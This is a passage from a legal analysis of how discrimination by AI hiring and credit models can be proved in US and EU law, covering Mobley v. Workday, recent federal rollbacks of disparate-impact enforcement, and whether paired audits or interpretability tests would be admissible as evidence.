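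The majority in Ricci allowed an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that everyone has a fair chance. That suggests employers should audit a model and choose between alternatives before they use it on real applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company that searched for a model with a smaller racial gap could face a claim for the search itself. The office gives little guidance on how to distinguish such a search from ordinary quality control, and a company that finds its model lowers applicants' scores because of their names has an obvious reason to fix it that is unrelated to racial balance.

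### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds such as racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a given origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses similar definitions.

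Direct discrimination is easier to apply to software than disparate treatment because an applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program that learned from earlier admissions how to sort applications. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. Today, the school could not defend such a program by saying that it only copied old decisions.

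European law also puts more of the burden of proof on the company than American law does. Once the applicant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none, and it loses if the court can't tell whether its explanation is true. Under McDonnell Douglas, an American employer only has to put forward a reason, and Lakisha loses if the court is left unsure about it.

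The claimant still has to prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination. In Madarassy v Nomura (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment aren't enough on their own, because they show only that discrimination is possible. In Royal Mail v Efobi (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant has to prove the initial facts, and that a court can't presume them just because the employer hasn't given an explanation.

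Two cases are especially helpful to people rejected by an opaque system. In Danfoss (1989), a Danish employer gave individual pay supplements under a system that its staff couldn't understand. Women earned about 7% less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. The case concerned pay, so applying it to a hiring model requires an argument by analogy, but the claimants faced much the same problem.

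In Essop v Home Office (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that people who claim indirect discrimination have to show that the test disadvantages their group, but don't have to explain the reason. The employer can still show that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up, or that the test is justified. So someone rejected by a language model doesn't have to explain why the model disadvantages their group, which even its developer might be unable to do.

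European courts consider whether the statistics show a real disadvantage, without a four-fifths guideline. The outcome often depends on the employer's justification. In Bilka (1986), a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The Court of Justice required the store to show that the exclusion served a real business need and was appropriate and necessary to meet it.

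### When is a proxy direct discrimination?

In Europe, a company can justify indirect discrimination, but it can justify direct discrimination only in narrow circumstances. Whether it can justify using a proxy therefore depends largely on which kind of discrimination that use counts as.

Some proxies are so closely tied to the protected attribute that courts treat them as the attribute itself. In Dekker (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that this was direct discrimination even though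 the council only wanted to help pensioners.

A weaker link isn't normally enough. In Lee v Ashers Baking (2018), a bakery in Northern Ireland had refused to ice "Support Gay Marriage" on a cake. The UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because people of every orientation support gay marriage. In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born outside the EU for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice held that country of birth alone can't establish someone's ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

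CHEZ (2015) is the closest case to the bank's postcode rule. A Bulgarian electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district on poles six or seven metres high, where residents couldn't read them. In other districts, the meters were at about 1.7 metres. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who wasn't Roma, complained. The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents, and left the national court to decide whether it had. The practice could be direct discrimination even though some of the people affected weren't Roma.

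Lawyers who want courts to classify more proxies as direct discrimination can build on this. A model that gives weight to a postcode only because it predicts race treats applicants as a prejudiced lender would, and James shows that the company's good intentions are no defence. A model can also combine many weak cues that together identify a group almost as well as a recorded field. If a company could justify such a system as indirect discrimination, it would be better off than one that openly asked applicants for their sex and used the answer in the same way.

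On the other hand, the bank rejects white people in A as well as Black people, and approves Black people in B. Calling that direct discrimination would blur a distinction that both branches of the law depend on. It could also forbid a lender to use information that predicts risk, without giving the lender a chance to explain why it uses it. CHEZ concerned a company's reasons, which its managers could give evidence about, but it is hard to say what "reason" a model has for giving weight to a postcode.

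The objection succeeds for an ordinary correlated input such as the bank's postcode, where a fifth of the people in A are white. It is less convincing for a model that first computes something very close to race or sex and then uses the result. No court has said how close the match must be, and 80% is far from the exact correspondence in Dekker and James. The bank also may not know why the postcode predicts default. If postcode A carries a risk independent of race, the bank can answer a charge of direct discrimination, but if the postcode predicts default only because it predicts race, the applicant has a plausible argument based on CHEZ.

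### What federal agencies did after April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), he also told agencies to review pending cases based on disparate impact. He instructed the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

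The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that workers would receive letters giving them 90 days to sue. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* reports that one of them sued the EEOC instead, arguing that the agency has a legal duty to investigate such charges.

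In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules and leaving the standard to the courts. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

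The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination, and it proposes three limits:

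- An employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
- The applicant has to plead and prove that the particular practice, and nothing else, caused the gap.
- The applicant has to prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

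The third limit would greatly affect the search for less discriminatory models. If a court applied this limit to lending, the bank's alternative to the postcode model would fail because it is one point less accurate, even though it removes most of the gap in approvals. Under the first limit, an employer might be able to defend almost any model that had some plausible connection to the job.

These limits are hard to reconcile with Griggs, in which Duke Power lost despite a finding that it hadn't intended to discriminate. The office acknowledges that finding but replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race. The office has stronger support in Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination.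 If the Court takes the same approach to Title VII, the office may have predicted the law correctly. For now, the office's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the Civil Rights Act applies the same test to an automated screen as to any other, which is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer that can't explain why its model rejects people would struggle to meet that test under the 1991 rules, and would find it much easier under the office's version.

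The EEOC has continued to withdraw its own documents, announcing on 29 October 2026 that it had rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. It also plans to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines*, the source of the four-fifths guideline, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Courts could still use their significance tests, which don't depend on the *Uniform Guidelines*.

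Evidence of group gaps may also become harder to find. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending companies' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforce. Companies with at least 100 employees have had to file these reports since 1966, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The reports can suggest where to investigate, but they can't prove that a hiring model had a disparate impact because they don't cover rejected applicants.

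### What private claimants and states can still do

None of these steps changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the Justice Department's opinion. An applicant who believes that a hiring model has a disparate impact can still file a charge with the EEOC, obtain permission to sue and go to court, but she or her lawyer will have to pay for the statistical analysis.

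The law on disparate impact in lending depends on the type of loan. The Supreme Court held in Inclusive Communities (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore warns mortgage lenders that they still risk such claims, and predicts that the new credit rule will matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact, so a court could still disagree with the bureau about those types of credit.

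In federally funded programmes, private individuals haven't been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so enforcement depended on the agencies and their regulations. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Someone who objects to the effects of a university's neutral admissions model now has little federal law to rely on unless she can show intent to discriminate.

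Several states go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. The zip code ban addresses much the same conduct as the bank's postcode rule, but only in employment. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules for employment, housing, lending and other areas.

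The federal government may challenge some of these laws. The April 2025 order asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Fourteen state attorneys general responded to the wider federal retreat on 17 September 2026 with guidance stating that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending and employment, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

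### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and users of AI but doesn't change the definition of discrimination or the burden of proof. Most systems that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk under the Act. Their developers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, the Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose.

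The Act doesn't set a maximum gap or require a paired audit or a concept test. A developer could comply with the Act's data duties and still sell a model that responds to names. An applicant would then have to bring an ordinary discrimination claim.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The directives on direct and indirect discrimination already apply to a company that uses such a model.

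## How would each test fare as legal evidence?

An American court would probably admit a carefully designed paired audit, and would have good reason to exclude most concept tests. But a disparate-impact claim requires evidence of a gap in outcomes between groups, which neither test measures. Such claims are central to Mobley v. Workday, a closely watched lawsuit over AI hiring.

### What Derek Mobley alleges

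Workday sells recruiting software that scores and sorts job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday objected that he hadn't disclosed his race. Judge Rita Lin replied that the software could plausibly have inferred it because his degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

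She let his disparate-impact claims go ahead and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants.

The number of rejections helped persuade the judge, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. But some applicants have much lower chances than others, and among the many people who apply for 100 jobs, some will get no offers even from a fair system.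 The judge had to decide only whether the allegation was enough to begin a lawsuit, and she found that it was.

On 22 June 2026 she ruled on a later version of the complaint. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't cover people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it. She rejected this because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The claims about Black applicants,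 women and people over 40 continue.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### What each result could prove

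| Result | What it could help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own résumé gets a different answer under another name | The name was a but-for cause of the model's answer (disparate treatment) | The company's intent, and whether it followed the model |
| Many matched pairs show a gap | The model treats the groups differently on average | Whether a particular applicant would have been accepted |
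| An edit of natural size along a race direction changes decisions | How the model used the name, if other evidence shows that it did | Whether the direction carries race or something correlated with it |
| A probe predicts race from the activations | The model had the information | Whether any decision depended on it |
| Selection rates differ between groups | The first step of a disparate-impact claim | What caused the difference, and whether the employer can justify it |

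In a disparate-treatment case, the applicant usually looks for a comparator, someone in a similar position but outside her group whom the company treated better. *Private Again* (2026) points out that she also has to show that the company could have known her group. A paired audit provides an unusually good comparator because the two résumés are identical except for the name, such as Emily or Lakisha. It also shows that the model had the relevant information, since its answer changed with the name.

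An average gap is much less useful to an individual. In the audit of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model rejected about 2,450 Black-coded candidates and accepted the white-coded partners of 953 (39%). A claimant in a civil case has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so a rejected Black candidate would fall short on this evidence alone. Her lawyer would do better to rerun her résumé under other names, with the same model version, instructions and job advertisement.

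The remaining federal claims against Workday allege disparate impact, the theory that plaintiffs typically use against automated decisions, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025). The plaintiffs therefore need selection rates by group and evidence that the software caused the difference. A difference in a paired audit is neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact. A forklift-licence rule can exclude more women than men even if changing a name doesn't affect the result, and a model can penalise a name while the group's better qualifications make up for the penalty.

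Causation is currently a weak point for the plaintiffs, if Workday's account is right. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

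That split lets us compare the racial gap in interview rates with and without the feature. Suppose 20% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants reach an interview at employers that use the feature, compared with 20% and 15% at employers that don't. The gap is 6 points with the feature and 5 without it, so the feature accounts for about 1 point, provided the two sets of employers and their applicants are otherwise alike.

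A paired audit could support this by changing Morehouse on Mobley's résumé to a similar but predominantly white college. The audit might not show bias against Morehouse graduates, since Karvonen and Marks made this kind of change with other models and found that those models favoured graduates of Morehouse and Howard. The auditor would also have to repeat the audit for different employers. Workday says that two companies built its three disputed features using different data, and that each customer configures them.

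A concept test would add less. If a probe recovered race from the software's activations, that would not necessarily contradict the company's claim that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", because we would expect the word "Morehouse" in the input to leave some trace of race. The plaintiffs also do not need a concept test to identify the practice they are challenging, because Judge Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as specific enough, at least at the start of the case.

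### Can a model's activations show intent?

Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims failed because he hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Under the precedents Judge Lin followed, a company's knowledge that its policy harms a group isn't enough to prove intent. But she said he could ask to restore the claims if the exchange of evidence revealed intent, and his lawyers might one day want to offer evidence from inside a model.

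One argument for allowing it is that courts regularly infer people's motives from indirect evidence, and a race signal that demonstrably changes a model's answer is arguably better evidence of what drove a decision than a manager's recollection. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences a decision that someone else makes. If a company uses a model in the supervisor's role, an applicant could ask the court to treat the model's reliance on race like the supervisor's bias. In its 2024 order, the district court refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers when considering who counts as an employer's agent.

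On the other side, the Supreme Court held in Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979) that discriminatory purpose means acting because of a policy's effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A network that computes a lower score for "Lakisha" has no such purpose. Staub depended on the supervisor's own wish to harm the employee. Judge Lin's remarks about software concerned responsibility for a delegated task, but in the same order she required evidence of what Workday intended.

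This second view fits current law better. Internal evidence is more realistically useful for showing what a company knew. Suppose a vendor's engineers write a memo reporting that a small push along a race direction lowers applicants' scores, and the vendor releases the product anyway. The memo would show that the vendor knew of a risk. A memo about a paired audit would be more damaging, because it would show that the vendor knew identical résumés were getting different answers.

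Whether that knowledge amounts to intent is unsettled. The rule that awareness isn't enough to prove intent comes from cases about neutral policies, such as the preference for military veterans in Feeney. A model whose answer changes with the applicant's race isn't neutral in that sense, so an applicant could argue that a company that knowingly uses it is choosing to treat people differently by race. The company could answer that it kept the model because it was accurate, and would have preferred one whose answers didn't change with race. The applicant's argument seems stronger if the company could easily have fixed the problem.

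The vendor may also be the only party that knows a tool discriminates. Judge Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, while the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge noted that nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

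### Who can sue over a test?

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which normally means the defendant has harmed them. A tester who never wanted the job or flat may not seem to qualify.

In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), a company in Virginia told a Black tester that it had no apartments, and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had no such claim because the company had told him the truth. Testing has been central to enforcing the Act. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how investigators sent pairs of buyers with similar needs to agents to see whether the agents recommended different neighbourhoods.

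Testers' right to sue is less certain in employment. In Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services (2000), a federal appeals court in Chicago let two Black testers sue under Title VII, but not under section 1981, which covers race discrimination in contracts. The Supreme Court has since become stricter about what counts as harm. In a 2024 case about abortion drugs, it held that an organisation can't create standing for itself by spending money to investigate or oppose a defendant's actions, and it described Havens as an unusual case.

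A real applicant such as Mobley has standing because of his own rejections, and his expert can present an audit that uses invented résumés, even though an invented applicant can't sue. The rules on testers therefore matter mainly to campaign groups that want to sue without a rejected applicant.

France has gone further in accepting tests. Its highest criminal court allowed them as evidence in 2002, in a case about nightclubs that turned people away. Since 2006 the penal code has stated that discrimination is an offence even if the victim applied only to expose it, provided the discrimination is proved. The provision refers to people who applied, so it is doubtful whether a résumé from someone who doesn't exist would be enough for a conviction.

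### The reliability test for experts

In federal courts, an expert's evidence has to satisfy Rule 702. Garrett (2024), in *AI and Rule 702*, sets out the wording in force since December 2023. The side offering the expert has to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993) suggests several things for a judge to consider:

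- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether it has been through peer review
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant experts generally accept it

No single point is decisive. Some state courts instead use an older rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which depends on general acceptance alone. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that the court in *Frye* excluded a lie-detector test because scientists had not accepted it.

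A paired audit does well on these points. Its significance test has a stated error rate, which the auditor can check with placebo names. Economists have published such studies for decades, and courts have long dealt with housing tests. The other side's best objection would be that the audit doesn't match the case, for example because the expert wrote a short prompt while the employer's included a full job description. The other side could also argue that the names signal class. A judge would probably leave the second objection to cross-examination.

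TCAV has been peer reviewed, but its error rate is the main difficulty. Pfau and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and found far too many false positives with the standard version and far fewer with their own. Nobody has published an error rate for detecting reliance on race in a hiring model.

An expert's choices could make things worse. Suppose she tests 24 layers with a 5% chance of a false positive at each, and reports any layer that comes out positive. If the layers were independent, she would find "sensitivity to race" in a model that ignores it with probability

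1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but she couldn't tell the court what it was. There is also no agreed standard for choosing the layer, the examples or the contrast set, so two competent experts could choose differently and reach opposite conclusions. Garrett's *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence* highlights that the committee that drafted the 2023 amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible, but TCAV's error rate is unknown.

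Steering raises a similar problem because the result depends on how far the expert pushes the model's activations. If an applicant's expert offered the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, the lender's lawyer would object that it pushed the activations 40 times as far as a name does. The expert would have no random pushes of the same length to offer for comparison.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* offers the best available case for admitting evidence from internal tests. In some tasks, including credit scoring with Llama 3.1, swapping the stated gender showed little bias while steering showed a lot. The researchers then replaced stated gender with names, grouped by how strongly they signalled a gender. As the signal grew stronger, the gap in the model's outputs rose towards the steering estimate. A judge should want this kind of confirmation, because the internal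 result predicted something that anyone can observe. But the paper covers few tasks and gives no general error rate. And if strongly gendered names produce a gap, the applicant could present the paired audit that used those names instead.

Daubert also contains an argument for admitting a concept test, because the Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with evidence that is shaky but admissible. A judge sitting without a jury might be willing to hear a concept test alongside a paired audit, as an explanation of a gap that the audit had already established. The concept test should fail if it is the only evidence of discrimination.

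No published court decision appears to have admitted or excluded evidence from a model's activations as of December 2026. The closest comparisons offer little support for concept tests. *AI Takes the Stand* describes mixed results for AI-generated evidence, which courts excluded when the expert couldn't verify the output or explain the method, as in the Celsius bankruptcy. The Justice Speakers Institute reports that no court has examined facial recognition rigorously under Daubert and then admitted it as proof of identity, although police use it widely. Wide use doesn't establish scientific acceptance, for facial recognition or for interpretability tools.

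### Getting access to the model and the data

A paired audit of a public model needs only an account. Auditing an employer's own system from outside usually means sending in false applications, which the website's terms may forbid. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that researchers who broke such terms to study discrimination wouldn't be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company could still close their accounts.

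The parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from each other, but Mobley's lawyers have had limited success. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday hadn't given it to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday hadn't waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

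The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, the evidence most needed for a disparate-impact claim. She found that Workday didn't control the data because its contract gives each customer ownership, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. The plaintiffs have to ask the employers instead, and some employers have told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Because Workday uses its own tools to hire, these reports may show what the company knew about racial gaps.

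Even complete records might not include race. In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Beeler accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the data set used to evaluate bias. Without such labels, an expert has to estimate race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) proposes a way for courts to decide how much access to give an applicant. The judge first asks whether the company controls the evidence she needs, then works out the minimum access that would let her present her claim properly. The company may offer a substitute if it would still reveal any evidence that supports her claim.

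For a disparate-treatment claim, that minimum might be permission to submit matched résumés to a copy of the system as it was when it rejected her. For disparate impact, it would be the applicants' scores, outcomes and race or sex. A concept test needs white-box access, which the employer often can't give because it rents the model from a developer that isn't part of the lawsuit. Persuading a judge to order that access would be hard, because the test proves less than the other two kinds of evidence.

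Records also disappear, and a vendor may update or retire a model within months. Rerunning a test on the model's successor is poor evidence of what the earlier version did. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

In the EU, a refusal to give information can count as evidence. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. In Meister (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to see the file on the person hired, but that a national court could consider the company's complete silence, along with other facts, when deciding whether to presume discrimination. By the same reasoning, a company that refused any test of its model would risk having a court count the refusal against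 it, although the refusal alone wouldn't prove discrimination.

Applicants can also use EU data-protection law. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a paired audit reports. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

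### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them, and the employer must publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

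Comparing how many applicants in each group score above that median can hide large disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 18 of them are white, the ratio for interviews is 2 / 18 ≈ 0.11. The published audit doesn't have to include that ratio. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, describes Stanford research in which a tool could similarly pass an overall audit and still systematically screen out particular groups.

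The law doesn't require a paired audit or any internal test, so the figures it requires can't show whether a tool relies on race or sex. It also leaves out age and disability, two of the main grounds in Mobley's case. It sets no minimum ratio, and an employer that publishes a very poor one may keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance.

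An applicant could still use a poor ratio as a starting point for a disparate-impact claim. The employer would also struggle to claim the privilege that protects Workday's private tests, because it commissions the audit to comply with a law and has to publish the results.

Enforcement has been weak, though Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 a day for each violation. The city checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The state comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to a December 2025 audit.

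### Is removing a race direction itself discrimination?

A company that learns its model responds to race might want to remove the race direction from the model. No reported court decision deals with such an edit, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

The affine edit described earlier raised Lakisha Brown's logit difference by a point and lowered the average white applicant's by a point. A white applicant who started at 0.9 would fall to −0.1 with the same reduction and lose the job. He could argue that the company built the edit from racial labels, for a racial purpose, and lowered his score because the model represented him as white. He could also cite the ban on adjusting test scores by race and Ricci v. DeStefano, the case about the firefighters' exam. The Office of Legal Counsel's stricter view would help him.

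The company could reply that a point of his original 0.9 came from his name, and that he had no right to it. After the edit, the same résumé gets the same answer under either name, as the but-for test requires. Employers also remove names from résumés because of race, and few people would call that discrimination against white applicants. The firefighters in Ricci had already taken their exam, whereas a company can edit its model before anyone applies. Lower courts have also given some support to distinguishing motive from treatment. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to race-neutral admission rules at a selective Virginia school, even though the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

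The company's argument is convincing if the edit changes only what it is meant to change. If the direction also carries seniority, as in the toy model with the junior women, the edit favours a woman over an equally qualified man, and he would have a good claim. An engineer who keeps adjusting the edit until the groups' selection rates match is in a much weaker legal position than one who stops once names no longer affect decisions, because the first is aiming at a racial result. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose after the edit by more than removing the bias could explain, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to know what caused the rest of the increase.

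A careful company would therefore run paired audits before and after the edit, and check that the model still ranks applicants by their qualifications. It would also have to decide whether its lawyers should direct the work, which may keep the results secret, as Workday's are. But a company that relies on privileged tests in its own defence normally has to disclose them.
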